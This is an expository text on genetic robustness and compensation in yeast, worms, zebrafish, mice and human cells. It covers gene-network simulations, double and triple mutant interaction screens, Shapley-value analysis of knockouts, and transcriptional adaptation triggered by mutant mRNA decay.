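With a = 100, as in most of the runs, f is almost a switch that turns a gene on if its inputs add up to more than zero and off if they add up to less. The network starts from a fixed pattern of activity and runs until the pattern stops changing, and that final pattern is its phenotype. The simulation counted a network that had not settled within 100 steps as a failure of development and discarded it.

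Each run began with 500 copies of one stable network. The networks mated at random for 400 generations, while mutation occasionally replaced one of the numbers w_ij with a new random one. Siegal and Bergman tested sensitivity to mutation by changing one number at a time and measuring how far the final pattern shifted. Under strong selection for the founder's pattern, sensitivity dropped sharply within a few generations. It dropped about as quickly under weaker selection, and it also dropped when any stable pattern was acceptable. In that last case the final patterns had drifted far from the founder's, so selection was not holding the phenotype in place.

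There was still some selection, because networks that never settled could not reproduce. In the simulation without selection for a pattern, parents that produced many unstable offspring also contributed less to the next generation. Siegal and Bergman removed this second effect by letting each pair produce offspring until one was stable, and robustness still evolved. The simulation therefore shows that a requirement for stable development can produce robustness as a by-product, but not that robustness appears without any selection.

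The switch-like rule suggests why stability and robustness go together. Changing one input will rarely turn off a gene whose inputs add up to 2.5, but if they add up to 0.1, a small change in any input may turn the gene off, and it may flip back and forth as other genes change. Networks with many genes near the threshold are therefore likely to be both unstable and sensitive to mutation, so discarding unstable networks tends to leave the robust ones.

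Siegal and Bergman compared networks in which 14%, 40% or 75% of the possible connections existed, and found that those with more connections became more robust. The most connected networks improved the most, although they were not especially robust at the start. The share of mutations that left their development stable rose from 73% to 95%. A later simulation, *Why and how genetic canalization evolves in gene regulatory networks* (2016), found that the number of connections had little influence, so Siegal and Bergman's result may depend on how the model is built.

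Each mutation in the simulation changed one connection, whereas a knockout removes every effect that a gene has on the others. The simulation allowed no new connections or duplicated genes, and it counted oscillating patterns as failures, although some gene networks in real cells work by oscillating. Siegal and Bergman found it hard to imagine a natural setting in which an organism needed stable development but its form didn't matter, though they suggested a species colonizing a territory with almost unlimited resources. Their argument doesn't need such a setting, because selection for stable development could act alongside selection for a particular form.

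In 2003, Bergman and Siegal simulated gene knockouts and, according to Niven, found that populations founded by a network with one missing gene varied far more than populations founded by an intact network. Losing almost any well-connected gene might therefore expose hidden differences, as Rutherford and Lindquist had found for Hsp90. Bergman and Siegal supported this with yeast data in which gene activity varied more among knockout strains than among wild-type cultures. This is weak support, because strains that lack different genes would probably differ from one another even if the wild type buffered nothing.

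### Chains of partial substitutes

*Networked buffering*, which Whitacre wrote with Axel Bender in 2010, proposes a way for many parts to share the work of a lost one. Each part must be able to do more than one job, and the parts' jobs must overlap only partly. Suppose that Ann can do jobs X and Y, and Ben can do Y and Z. Ann is spare on X and Ben is working on Y when the only person doing Z leaves. Ann can't do Z, but she can take over Y so that Ben can move to Z. A spare worker on X has then made up for a loss on Z, although nobody can do both X and Z.

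Whitacre and Bender tested the idea in a simulation of proteins. Each protein had a fixed capacity that it could divide between at most two traits, and the environment required a certain amount of each trait. After a mutation disabled some proteins, the simulation made small changes to how each remaining protein divided its capacity and kept those that helped meet the requirements. As in the simulations of evolvability that Whitacre described, they compared redundant proteins with degenerate ones, which here overlapped in only one of their two traits.

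Systems with partial overlap survived more combinations of lost genes, and their advantage grew with the size of the system. Whitacre and Bender then let only proteins that shared a function with the lost ones respond. This eliminated the advantage of partial overlap, while the systems of identical proteins did as well as before. They concluded that roughly half the robustness of the systems with partial overlap came from proteins that shared no function with the lost ones.

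These responses would be hard to find in a laboratory. After a single loss in the simulation, many proteins often changed what they were doing, but most changed only slightly. A geneticist looking for a gene that had taken over would not find one, and might miss the response if the assay ignored small changes. However, the simulation assumes that proteins can move freely between jobs whenever this helps, so it shows that chains of partial substitutes can work, but not how often cells use them.

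### How much each explanation accounts for

Andreas Wagner argued in a 2005 review that distributed robustness, his name for network buffering, is at least as important as gene duplication for surviving mutations. *Networked buffering* puts its share in yeast at "more than half" in one passage and "roughly half" in another. The case for distributed robustness rests partly on how little duplicates seem to explain. Wagner's small yeast study had found no sign that more similar duplicates are better backups, and he pointed out that many duplicates no longer have the same function.

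This kind of evidence can show that many null results aren't due to duplicate genes, but not that they're due to networks. Sanjuán and Nebot similarly infer that distributed robustness is widespread in worms because about 90% of single-copy genes can be silenced without a detectable effect. But the same result would appear if the worms didn't need many of those genes in the laboratory, or if RNA interference left enough of the genes' products behind.

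Papp and colleagues used their model of yeast metabolism to separate these explanations. They estimated that 37–68% of the dispensable metabolic genes were unnecessary in the tested conditions but would matter in others. Duplicates compensated for 15–28%, and only 4–17% were dispensable because the network could reroute its fluxes. For more than half of the genes that didn't matter in rich medium, the model predicted conditions in which they would matter, and experiments can test those predictions.

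| Source of the estimate | What it counted | Duplicates | Network buffering | Not needed in the tested conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gu and coauthors, 2003 | Yeast deletions with weak or no effect in five media | At least a quarter | Not separated | Not separated |
| Wagner | Robustness to mutation, mainly in yeast | Half or less | Half or more | Not separated |
| Papp and colleagues | Dispensable genes in a model of yeast metabolism | 15–28% | 4–17% | 37–68% |
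| Whitacre and Bender | Simulated proteins with partly overlapping functions | None in the model | About half, with the rest from direct substitutes | None in the model |

The yeast estimates largely agree about duplicates, and genetic interaction data from double mutants also put their contribution at about 25%. The estimates differ mostly on the remaining genes, partly because their definitions differ. The share Wagner attributes to the network can include genes that Papp and colleagues would count as unnecessary in the tested conditions.

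The boundary between these two explanations is not always clear either. Yeast in rich medium, for example, can import tryptophan instead of making it. If the wild type makes none in that medium, deleting a gene for making tryptophan removes something the cell wasn't using. If the wild type makes some and imports the rest, the mutant has to import more, which is a small case of rerouting. Flux balance analysis can misclassify such genes because it assumes that cells use only the most efficient routes. If real cells also use less efficient ones, the model would count a gene as unused when the cell is compensating for its loss. The assumption that mutants always find the best remaining route has the opposite effect, because it makes rerouting look more successful than it may be.

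I find the estimate from Papp and colleagues more informative about metabolism because it measures rerouting directly in a model, instead of attributing to rerouting whatever duplicate genes can't explain.

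## Deleting two or more genes at once

Deleting a second gene can reveal whether something was compensating for the loss of the first. Geneticists test this by building double mutants and comparing each one's fitness with the fitness expected from the two single mutants.

The usual prediction is a product. Suppose that losing gene A lowers fitness to 0.9 of the wild type's and losing gene B lowers it to 0.8. If the two losses are unrelated, losing B should cost the A mutant the same proportion of its fitness as it costs the wild type, so the double mutant's fitness should be 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The genetic interaction between the two genes is the difference between the observed fitness and this prediction:

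ε = w(both deleted) − w(A deleted) × w(B deleted)

If the double mutant's fitness is 0.2, ε is 0.2 − 0.72 = −0.52, a strong negative interaction. If the double mutant dies, ε is −0.72, and the pair is synthetic lethal because the cell can survive either loss alone. A fitness of 0.8 would give a small positive interaction of 0.08.

For two fully redundant genes the prediction is 1 × 1 = 1, so any harm from losing both is a negative interaction. In the device from the first section, where the output needs C and at least one of A and B, the interaction between A and B is −1. The interaction between A and C is 0. Removing C alone reduces the output to 0, so the predicted and actual outputs without both A and C are also 0. In yeast, a deletion that is lethal by itself makes such interactions undetectable in the same way, so geneticists have to use weakened versions of essential genes to find out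 what they interact with.

Multiplying is a convention that suits some measurements better than others. Chitra, Arnold and Raphael (2025), in *Resolving discrepancies between chimeric and multiplicative measures of higher-order epistasis*, explain that researchers typically multiply when they measure the size of a population and add when they measure its growth rate. The two rules are consistent, because a deletion that subtracts a fixed amount from the growth rate divides the final population by a fixed factor. But someone who applies the wrong rule may get the wrong sign for an interaction. If the fitness values in the example are growth rates, adding the losses of 0.1 and 0.2 predicts a fitness of 0.7, while multiplying predicts 0.72. A double mutant at 0.71 then has a positive interaction under the additive rule and a negative one under the multiplicative rule. Strong interactions, such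 as synthetic lethality, have the same sign under both.

### What the sign suggests

A negative interaction suggests that two genes support the same function by separate routes. The review *Synthetic rescue in Saccharomyces cerevisiae* gives the example of DNA repair. Yeast has several partly redundant ways to repair damage, so a cell may tolerate a defect in one as long as another still works, but losing both can be disastrous.

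A positive interaction between non-essential genes suggests that they work in the same pathway. Suppose that a cell without a particular pathway has a fitness of 0.8. Deleting the gene for any one step stops the pathway, so deleting a second does no further harm. The double mutant's fitness is still 0.8, higher than the 0.64 expected from multiplying the single mutants' fitnesses. Sometimes a double mutant is healthier than the sicker of the two single mutants, which geneticists call suppression. This can happen if the first deletion makes a toxic substance build up and the second stops the cell from making it.

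These are only the simplest interpretations. A cell weakened by one deletion may also tolerate an unrelated deletion poorly, which would give a negative interaction between genes that don't back each other up.

### Crossing thousands of deletion strains

In *Systematic genetic analysis with ordered arrays of yeast deletion mutants* (2001), Amy Tong and colleagues described a way to make double mutants in bulk. They crossed a query strain lacking one gene with an array of about 4,700 strains, each lacking a different non-essential gene. Each cross gives diploid cells with one working copy of each gene. When these cells form spores, about a quarter of the spores inherit both deletions. The two deletions carry resistance to different drugs, so only the double mutants grow on medium containing both drugs. If no colony appears, the pair is probably synthetic lethal. Genes that lie close together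 on a chromosome are an exception, because a spore rarely inherits both deletions, so a missing colony is not evidence of synthetic lethality.

One of the query genes was *BNI1*, which helps organize the cell's internal skeleton. Weitzman reports in *Double mutations* that 67 of the 4,700 genes tested were possible partners, whose loss together with *BNI1* killed or weakened the cell. Adding seven more query genes expanded the network to 291 interactions among 204 genes.

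The same laboratories later extended the method to about 90% of yeast genes, making more than 23 million double mutants (Costanzo, VanderSluis and colleagues, 2016, *A global genetic interaction network maps a wiring diagram of cellular function*). For 868 essential genes, they used mutants whose protein fails when the cells are warm, and grew them at an intermediate temperature where the protein still partly worked. They found nearly a million interactions, about 550,000 negative and 350,000 positive.

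That is about 4% of the double mutants. *Advancing Risk Gene Discovery Across the Allele Frequency Spectrum* similarly reports that under 5% of yeast double mutants deviate from the product, and concludes that most randomly paired genes act independently under standard conditions. At the intermediate threshold that Costanzo and colleagues used to compare genes, the average gene had about 100 negative interactions and 65 positive ones. Essential genes had about five times as many interactions as non-essential genes. So a non-essential gene usually has some partners whose loss would make it matter, but an experimenter who picked a second gene at random would probably miss them.

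The signs of the interactions only partly matched their simple interpretations. Positive interactions between non-essential genes were more common than expected by chance when their proteins bind each other, as they should be if losing one part already disables the whole complex. But among pairs of essential genes in the same complex, 63% interacted negatively, probably because the mutations weakened these genes without fully disabling them. A cell might survive one mutation that reduces a vital complex to 60% of its normal capacity, but not a second that reduces it to 36%. Positive interactions between essential genes matched no known relationship between their functions, although repeated screens found them as reliably as the negative ones.

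A gene's full set of interactions, or profile, is more informative than any single interaction, because genes that work together tend to interact with the same partners. Costanzo and colleagues used this to infer the function of an uncharacterized essential gene, whose profile resembled those of genes that trim the ends of messenger RNA. They then showed that a mutant with a weakened version of the gene trimmed its RNA badly, and named the gene *IPA1*. *Protein Complexes are Central in the Yeast Genetic Landscape* (Michaut, Baryshnikova and colleagues, 2011) describes a related pattern, in which almost all the interactions within a group of genes, or between two groups, have the same sign. Such groups often correspond to a protein complex or a biological process, and measurement error is unlikely to produce them.

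Profiles also linked six little-known genes to the cell's supply of amino acids. All six had strong negative interactions with *ARO1*, a gene needed to make aromatic amino acids such as tryptophan and phenylalanine, as did the genes for two transporters that import these amino acids. Costanzo and colleagues suspected that the six genes help put the transporters in place, and found that mutants lacking these genes took up less phenylalanine. Losing either synthesis or import alone may do little harm, but the double mutant shows that the cell relies on having at least one of them.

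About 1,000 genes, most of them non-essential, had few interactions of either sign. Costanzo and colleagues suggest that these genes' connections would appear only in other environments or in strains with other mutations. Some of the genes may have so many backups that deleting two genes at once reveals no interaction. One family of transporter genes whose members compensate for one another had fewer interactions than usual.

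### Three genes and more

Deleting a pair of genes can give a null result for the same reasons as deleting one. In *Systematic Analysis of Complex Genetic Interactions*, Kuzmin, VanderSluis and colleagues (2018) tested triple mutants by crossing 182 double-mutant query strains with about 1,200 deletion strains. They also screened the two single mutants corresponding to each double mutant, since a triple mutant may grow poorly only because two of its three deletions interact. After accounting for these two-gene interactions, they found 3,196 negative three-gene interactions in 195,666 triple mutants.

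These three-gene interactions were weaker than those between pairs. They often joined related genes, but were more likely than pairwise interactions to connect distant processes. Kuzmin and colleagues estimated that yeast has about 100 times as many three-gene interactions as two-gene ones. But 6,000 genes form about 36 billion triples, some 2,000 times the number of pairs, so a random triple is still less likely to interact than a random pair.

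Predicting the fitness of a triple mutant is harder than predicting that of a double mutant. Chitra and colleagues distinguish two formulas for measuring interactions. The difference formula, which Kuzmin and colleagues used, subtracts the predicted fitness from the observed fitness, and the ratio formula divides the observed fitness by the predicted fitness. The two formulas always agree on the sign of an interaction between two genes, but they can disagree for three. Suppose that each of three deletions is harmless alone and that any two together halve fitness, so every pair has an interaction of −0.5. The difference formula predicts a triple mutant with a fitness of 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 − 0.5 = −0.5, which is impossible. A nearly dead triple mutant with a fitness of 0.05 is above that prediction, so it counts as a positive interaction. The ratio formula predicts 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125, so the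 same mutant counts as a negative interaction.

Chitra and colleagues used the ratio formula to recalculate 7,957 three-gene interactions from two studies by Kuzmin's group, and 12% changed sign. The recalculation also added nearly 500 negative interactions, which involved genes with signs of functional redundancy more often than expected by chance. The choice of formula matters most for identifying backups, because researchers use negative interactions as the evidence for them.

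A triple mutant can also show which protein takes over when two others are missing. *Systematic triple-mutant analysis uncovers functional connectivity between pathways involved in chromosome regulation* examined yeast without Asf1 and Cac1, two proteins that help package DNA. In this double mutant, a third protein, Rdh54, compensated for their absence and bound more strongly than usual to the packaged DNA.

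Combinations of more than three genes matter in at least some traits. Taylor and Ehrenreich (2014), in *Genetic Interactions Involving Five or More Genes Contribute to a Complex Trait*, traced an unusual colony shape in the offspring of a yeast cross to variants at five places in the genome. Deleting the responsible gene at any one of them abolished the trait. Unlike genes that back each other up, all five are necessary, so single deletions were enough to confirm each gene's role, but only in strains with the combination of variants that produces the trait.

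### Human cells

In *Global genetic interaction network of a human cell maps conserved principles* (2026), Billmann, Costanzo and colleagues present the largest map of genetic interactions in human cells so far. They used HAP1, a laboratory cell line with one set of chromosomes, so they had to disrupt only one copy of each gene. They built cell lines each lacking one of 222 query genes, then used a DNA-cutting enzyme to disrupt more than 17,000 other genes in each line, one per cell. For every disruption, they compared how much rarer cells with that disruption became in the query line and in ordinary HAP1 cells. They made this comparison on a logarithmic scale, so their score is closer to the ratio formula than to the difference formula.

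*Conserved principles of genetic networks revealed through global mapping of genetic interactions* (Andrews, 2026) reports tests of about 4 million gene pairs, of which about 89,000, or a little over 2%, interacted. The interactions included thousands of extreme cases of synthetic lethality and suppression, and they grouped genes into complexes and pathways much as they had in yeast. Only 22% of single-gene disruptions in the same cells significantly changed growth, so many of the other genes could have functions that single disruptions don't reveal.

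The map covers about 2.5% of human gene pairs. In the University of Bonn's *Understanding How Genes Interact* (2026), Billmann says that "we cannot simply measure all gene pairs" and that researchers will have to predict the most promising ones. In *Functional modules predict cancer-relevant genetic interactions in mammalian cells* (2025), Lin, Gheorghe and colleagues took a similar approach, using principles from the yeast network to choose groups of human genes likely to interact. They then tested all pairs within two of these groups in eight cancer cell lines. Testing several lines matters because an interaction in one kind of cell need not occur in another.

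Other teams have exhaustively tested pairs within one class of genes. *Comprehensive interrogation of synthetic lethality in the DNA damage response* reports tests of all 149,878 pairs among 548 DNA-repair genes. The researchers knocked the genes down instead of cutting them, partly because cuts would have triggered the damage response and partly to include essential genes. Wolf, Leippe and colleagues (2025), in *The genetic interaction map of the human solute carrier superfamily*, knocked out pairs of genes from a family of about 450 transporters, many of which carry some of the same substances.

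Most of these maps record growth in one condition, so they are open to the same objection as single-gene screens. *Large-scale mapping of environmental-genetic interactions* argues for also measuring how interactions change between conditions. *Scaling perturbations* describes a map of 665,856 pairwise perturbations based on an RNA signal instead of growth, which could in principle reveal interactions in cells that grow normally.

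### Dividing the credit among A, B and C

Interaction scores describe pairs and triples of genes. Measuring how much each gene contributes requires one number per gene that takes all the combinations into account. Kaufman, Keinan and colleagues (2005), in *Quantitative Analysis of Genetic and Neuronal Multi-Perturbation Experiments*, took such a number from cooperative game theory, which studies how to divide earnings among players who work together. The genes are the players, the genes left intact in a cell form a group, and the cell's performance, such as its growth rate, is what the group earns.

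To calculate the Shapley value, start with none of the parts and install them one at a time. Credit each part with the improvement in performance at the moment of its installation. The credit depends on the order, so repeat this for every possible order and take the average. For n parts, the Shapley value of part i is

φ_i = (1/n!) Σ_R [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where R runs over all n! orders, S is the set of parts installed before i, and v is the performance of the device with only those parts in place.

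The device with output C AND (A OR B) has three parts and therefore six orders. Its output is 0 or 1, and one part gets all the credit in each order:

| Order of installation | Output starts on adding |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | C |
| A, C, B | C |
| B, A, C | C |
| B, C, A | C |
| C, A, B | A |
| C, B, A | B |

C starts the output in four of the six orders, and A and B start it in one each. The Shapley values are therefore 2/3 for C and 1/6 each for A and B. Removing one part from the complete device shows only what that part does when it is added last, so single removals give C all the credit and A and B none.

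The values always add up to the performance of the complete device, which is 1 here. Parts that have the same effect in every combination get equal values, and a part that never makes a difference gets 0. Values for separate tasks can also be added. Only the Shapley value meets all these conditions, which is the usual argument for preferring it to other averages.

### Single and multiple knockouts in a model of metabolism

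*Can single knockouts accurately single out gene functions?* (Deutscher, Meilijson and colleagues, 2008) used Shapley values to measure how much single knockouts miss. This required far more combinations of knockouts than any laboratory could make, so the researchers used a computer model of yeast metabolism with 619 genes and predicted growth by flux balance analysis, described in the last section. The simulated cells grew in air on glucose, without amino acids.

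Deutscher and colleagues first counted the lethal combinations of deletions in the model. Deleting any one of 101 genes was lethal. They then tested every pair of the remaining genes and random samples of 2 million triples and 2 million quadruples, counting a group as lethal only if no smaller group within it was. With each added gene, lethal groups made up a smaller share of all groups, but their number grew about tenfold, reaching some 200,000 for groups of four. They saw no practical way to find all such groups, and no obvious way to learn what each gene does from a list of 200,000 of them.

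To estimate the Shapley values, they simulated deleting the genes one after another in random order and recorded growth after each deletion. The errors were small with between 100,000 and a million of these experiments.

| Contribution to growth | Single knockouts | Multiple knockouts |
|---|---|---|
| Genes with a significant contribution | 131 | 215 |
| Share of the total contribution from the 101 essential genes | 96% | 94.8% |

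Single knockouts missed 84 of the 215 genes, or 39%, although Deutscher and colleagues give the figure as "some 33%". An earlier study with the same model attributed some contribution to 74% of the genes, so the size of the gap depends a good deal on what counts as a contribution.

But the genes that single knockouts missed contributed little to growth. The essential genes, which single knockouts find easily, accounted for about 95% of the contribution. Deleting genes one at a time would therefore still be a good way to find the ones growth depends on most.

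Part of this result comes from the arithmetic of the Shapley value. Suppose the device needs n parts like C, along with at least one of A and B. A gets the credit only when it comes after all n parts and before B, which happens in one out of every (n + 1)(n + 2) orders. With n = 1 that is the 1/6 from before. With n = 101 it is about 1 in 10,500, while each essential part gets nearly 1 in 101. Yet the device stops without the function that A and B share, just as it stops without any of the n parts. A very small Shapley value shows that losing the gene rarely makes a difference, but the cell may still depend on what the gene does.

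The gap was larger when Deutscher and colleagues looked separately at how well the network could make each of 41 ingredients of a new cell, including the 20 amino acids. Single knockouts linked 148 genes to at least one ingredient, with 970 links in all. Multiple knockouts linked 341 genes, with more than 2,600 links. For some ingredients, single knockouts identified only 20% of the contributing genes, and those genes accounted for only 40% of the contribution.

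The difference arises because growth needs every ingredient. Deleting a gene is lethal if the cell then can't make one of them, and such genes receive most of the credit for growth. Making a single ingredient may involve few essential genes and several alternative routes. In the model, this was especially true of amino acids.

A method that finds more links could also be making more errors. To check, Deutscher and colleagues grouped the ingredients by the genes linked to them, without using any chemical information. The links from multiple knockouts put the amino acids together and separated out the pyrimidines, a class of DNA and RNA building blocks, while the links from single knockouts did neither. This supports the extra links as a set but doesn't confirm any one of them.

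These results come from a simulated metabolism, and flux balance analysis tends to overestimate how well mutants grow. Single deletions were lethal 13% less often in the model than in real yeast, and pairs 28% less often. If the medium had contained amino acids, the genes for making them would presumably have contributed less to growth. The model contains only metabolic genes, about a tenth of the genome, so we can't use it to estimate how many contributions single knockouts miss among genes for signaling or cell division.

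Kaufman and colleagues had applied the same approach to real cells, but on a much smaller scale. They used 21 experiments on yeast lacking various combinations of five genes that help cells copy DNA past damage from ultraviolet light. They estimated the missing results among the 32 possible combinations with a regression that explained about 80% of the variation in experiments they had left out. *RAD18* and *REV3* had the highest Shapley values. The fitted formula predicted that cells without *REV3*, which encodes a DNA-copying enzyme, would keep 39% of their ability to survive the damage, but cells without *RAD18* would keep none. Kaufman and colleagues inferred that another copying enzyme must be at work, and proposed the one encoded by *RAD30*.

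Experiments like this are hard to extend to a whole genome. Each added gene doubles the number of combinations, so 619 genes have about 10^186. Random sampling makes it unnecessary to test most of them, but the samples must include mutants with many genes deleted at once. Deutscher and colleagues needed a maximum of 4 to 10 simultaneous deletions, depending on the task, and thought in 2008 that such experiments on large pathways would become feasible in the foreseeable future. Ten years later, Kuzmin and colleagues made nearly 200,000 mutants, as many as some of these calculations need, but none had more than three deletions. They ran 1,092 screens, and covering every combination of three yeast genes with the same number of mutants per screen would take about 200 million.

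Even a complete set of combinations would leave some questions open, because a Shapley value is an average over situations that may have little in common. A has a value of 1/6, but adding it makes all the difference when C is present and B is absent, and none otherwise. Kaufman and colleagues calculated values for eight pairs of sensory neurons in worms, using experiments in which a laser had destroyed various combinations of them. One pair, called ASH, had a negative value for finding the source of an attractive chemical, meaning that the worms did better on average without it. Other experiments had shown that these neurons help the worm avoid toxic chemicals, which no one could have inferred from the negative value alone.

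You also can't tell from the value whether B was working all along or starts working only when A is lost. Removing any given combination of parts gives the same output in both cases, so the Shapley values and interaction scores are the same too.

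## Compensation set off by the deletion itself

Biologists can test whether a backup was already working by removing the same gene with two methods that affect the cell differently. Zebrafish researchers ended up doing this for many genes, and the two methods gave conflicting results.

For years, zebrafish researchers had used morpholinos, short synthetic strands that bind to a chosen messenger RNA and stop the cell from making protein from it. Injecting a morpholino into a very young embryo produces a knockdown. After DNA-cutting enzymes made knockouts easy, *Reverse genetic screening reveals poor correlation between morpholino-induced and mutant phenotypes* (Kok, Shin and colleagues, 2015) reported mutations in more than 20 genes, and only a small proportion of the mutants had defects as embryos. For ten of the genes, the mutants lacked the defects that earlier morpholino experiments had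 reported. In a comparison with a large public collection of zebrafish mutants, about 80% of published knockdown phenotypes were missing from the mutants.

A knockdown embryo may show a defect that the mutant lacks for several reasons. The morpholino may harm the embryo by acting on something other than its target. The mutant may still make some working protein. The egg may contain normal messenger RNA from the mother, which a morpholino blocks but a mutation in the embryo does not affect. Or the mutant may compensate for the loss in a way that the knockdown embryo does not.

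Kok and colleagues thought it unlikely that leftover protein or the mother's messenger RNA explained their results. They recommended defining a gene's function by its mutant phenotype and trusting a morpholino only if it reproduces that phenotype. This is good advice if the morpholino phenotypes are artifacts, but if the mutants are compensating, the knockdown is better evidence of what the gene does in the wild type.

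Some morpholinos certainly produce false phenotypes. Law and Sargent (2014), in *The Serine-Threonine Protein Kinase PAK4 Is Dispensable in Zebrafish*, knocked out a gene they had previously studied with morpholinos, and the fish were normal and fertile. They ruled out a duplicate gene and several ways the damaged gene might still have worked. They concluded that a morpholino can produce a false phenotype even when it passes the usual control, in which adding the gene's messenger RNA corrects the defect.

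### The egfl7 experiments

Rossi, Kontarakis and colleagues made the strongest early case for compensation in *Genetic compensation induced by deleterious mutations but not gene knockdowns* (2015). They studied *egfl7*, a gene for a protein that blood-vessel cells deposit around themselves. Mice without the gene had no obvious defects, but knockdowns in zebrafish, frogs and human cells severely disrupted vessel formation.

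Rossi and colleagues deleted four DNA letters from the zebrafish gene. Codons are three letters long, so the deletion shifts how every later codon is read. The predicted protein has 77 amino acids instead of 277, and the last 29 don't match the normal sequence. Fewer than 5% of the mutants had a brain hemorrhage. The others had no obvious defect, and the mutants grew into fertile adults. In contrast, a morpholino that reduced the normal protein by about 80% caused severe vessel defects.

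To test for side effects, the researchers injected the morpholino into the mutants. A mutant without Egfl7 has nothing for the morpholino to remove, so any new defect must be a side effect. They crossed fish that each had one damaged copy of the gene, injected all the offspring, and selected the embryos with vessel defects. If the morpholino had harmed embryos equally regardless of genotype, a quarter of those selected would have had no working copy.

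| Embryos with vessel defects | Two working copies | One working copy | No working copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected among 32 if the gene made no difference | 8 | 16 | 8 |
| Found with 1 nanogram of morpholino | 17 | 12 | 3 |
| Expected among 42 if the gene made no difference | 10.5 | 21 | 10.5 |
| Found with 0.5 nanograms | 21 | 20 | 1 |

The mutants were largely resistant to the morpholino, so most of the damage in normal embryos came from losing Egfl7. The result also makes it less likely that leftover protein kept the mutants healthy, because the morpholino would have removed that too and made them sick. However, embryos given 2 or 4 nanograms activated *p53*, a stress gene whose activation is often a sign of side effects, while those given 1 nanogram did not. Rossi and colleagues also knocked the gene down with CRISPR interference, which uses a disabled DNA-cutting enzyme to block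 a gene's transcription into RNA. This cut the messenger RNA by about 60% and again damaged the vessels.

The researchers then looked for what was protecting the mutants. Of more than 6,000 proteins they measured, only Emilin3a differed significantly, and the mutants had over five times as much of it as normal embryos. The messenger RNAs for Emilin3a and two related proteins were also more abundant in the mutants, but not after either kind of knockdown. Emilins share a region with Egfl7. When the researchers injected Emilin messenger RNA along with the morpholino, many more embryos developed normal circulation.

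This shows that extra Emilin can make up for a shortage of Egfl7, but not that the mutants need the extra Emilin. The extra Myf5 in mice without MyoD left the same question open. Rossi and colleagues claimed only that Emilins were at least partly responsible for the compensation, probably along with other proteins.

Other genes show a similar pattern. *tmem33 is essential for VEGF-mediated endothelial calcium oscillations and angiogenesis* reports that fish with a damaged *tmem33* gene had normal blood vessels and kidneys, unlike knockdown embryos, and that the mutants were less sensitive to the morpholino. But a gene that could compensate does not always do so. Experimentally increasing the activity of the zebrafish gene *smyd1a* can cure the muscle disease caused by losing its paralogue *smyd1b*, but according to *On Zebrafish Disease Models and Matters of the Heart*, *smyd1a* does not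 become more active on its own when *smyd1b* is lost.

Injecting the morpholino into a mutant is a good control, but the mutant's own compensation may hide a real effect. Cunningham, Bellipanni and colleagues (2020), in *Deletion of morpholino binding sites (DeMOBS) to assess specificity of morphant phenotypes*, instead proposed making small changes to the morpholino's binding site, outside the protein-coding sequence. The fish should then make the normal protein but resist the morpholino. If an injected fish still develops the defect, the morpholino must be acting on something else.

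### How faulty messenger RNA activates other genes

A mutant might respond because it lacks a protein that normally represses a paralogue, as happens in mice without RPL22. El-Brolosy and Stainier suggest using a knockdown to test for this kind of feedback. Knocking out or knocking down the gene for the enzyme HDAC1 increases the amount of its relative HDAC2, so the loss of the protein is probably the signal. If only the knockout causes a response, the signal must come from the damaged gene or its messenger RNA.

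The mutation itself, rather than the loss of the protein, set off the *egfl7* response. Embryos with one normal and one badly damaged copy of the gene activated the Emilin genes, although they could still make the protein. Rossi and colleagues also made a mutation that deleted three DNA letters, removing one amino acid without garbling the rest, and it did not activate the Emilin genes. In another gene, *vegfaa*, a damaging mutation activated the paralogue *vegfab*, but blocking the Vegfaa protein did not.

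El-Brolosy, Kontarakis and colleagues (2019), in *Genetic compensation triggered by mutant mRNA degradation*, found the same kind of response, transcriptional adaptation, in six zebrafish genes and four mouse genes. They proposed that it works as follows:

1. A mutation puts a stop signal too early in a gene's messenger RNA, or removes the normal one.
2. The cell detects the fault when it tries to make protein from the RNA, and destroys the RNA. For early stop signals, this process is called nonsense-mediated decay and depends on a protein called Upf1.
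3. Proteins involved in the decay enter the nucleus, where fragments of the destroyed RNA may guide them to genes with a similar sequence.
4. There they recruit other proteins that alter the packaging of the DNA, and those genes become more active.

The mutant looks healthier if one of the activated genes can do the lost gene's job. But transcriptional adaptation depends only on similarity between the genes, so it can also activate genes that don't help.

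The evidence is strongest for the first two steps. In the zebrafish and mouse mutants tested, supplying normal messenger RNA did not turn off the response, so the missing protein was not the trigger. Some mutations in two of the genes, *hbegfa* and *vcla*, created an early stop signal but hardly reduced the amount of messenger RNA, and these mutations did not activate the related genes. Removing Upf1 from three kinds of mutant reduced the decay of the messenger RNA and stopped the response.

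El-Brolosy and colleagues also triggered the response without a mutation, by injecting normal zebrafish embryos with RNA lacking the chemical cap that protects messenger RNA from destruction. When the RNA came from the gene *hif1ab*, the related gene *epas1a* was more active six hours after fertilization. RNA altered to resist destruction had no effect, and neither did RNA made only from the parts of *hif1ab* that don't resemble *epas1a*.

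Sequence similarity did not fully predict which genes would respond. In mouse cells lacking one of three genes, at least half of the genes similar in sequence to the missing one became more active, compared with at most 21% of the others. Hundreds of genes changed activity in each case, and some of these changes were probably ordinary consequences of losing the protein.

### Deleting more of the gene can do more harm

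If decaying RNA is the trigger, a mutant that makes no RNA from the gene should not respond. El-Brolosy and colleagues tested this by deleting either the whole gene or its promoter, the DNA where transcription begins. For three zebrafish genes and three mouse genes, these mutants did not activate the related genes, and they were often sicker. Fish without the *alcama* promoter had an abnormally long heart chamber, but fish with a small damaging mutation in the gene did not. In worms, *Transcriptional adaptation in Caenorhabditis elegans* describes three mutations that put an early stop signal in the gene *unc-89* and had no obvious effect, while a large deletion that included part of the promoter caused sterility and slow growth.

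Fish without the entire *egfl7* gene had pronounced vessel defects, and their Emilin genes were less active than in the original mutants. The weaker Emilin response could explain the defects, but deleting all of *egfl7* should also remove the gene for a small regulatory RNA, *mir126b*. That gene lies in one of *egfl7*'s introns, stretches that the cell cuts out of the RNA before making protein. Other researchers have attributed the vessel defects of some *Egfl7* mutant mice to the loss of the corresponding RNA. The promoter deletions in other genes are therefore better evidence that the response protects mutants.

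These results also help explain which knockouts transcriptional adaptation can affect. The yeast consortium replaced the whole coding sequence with a cassette, so its strains should make no faulty messenger RNA from the missing gene. Transcriptional adaptation therefore probably doesn't explain why thousands of yeast deletions have no visible effect. It is a more plausible explanation in zebrafish and mice, where many knockouts are small mutations and the cell still transcribes the gene.

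### What newer work has added and disputed

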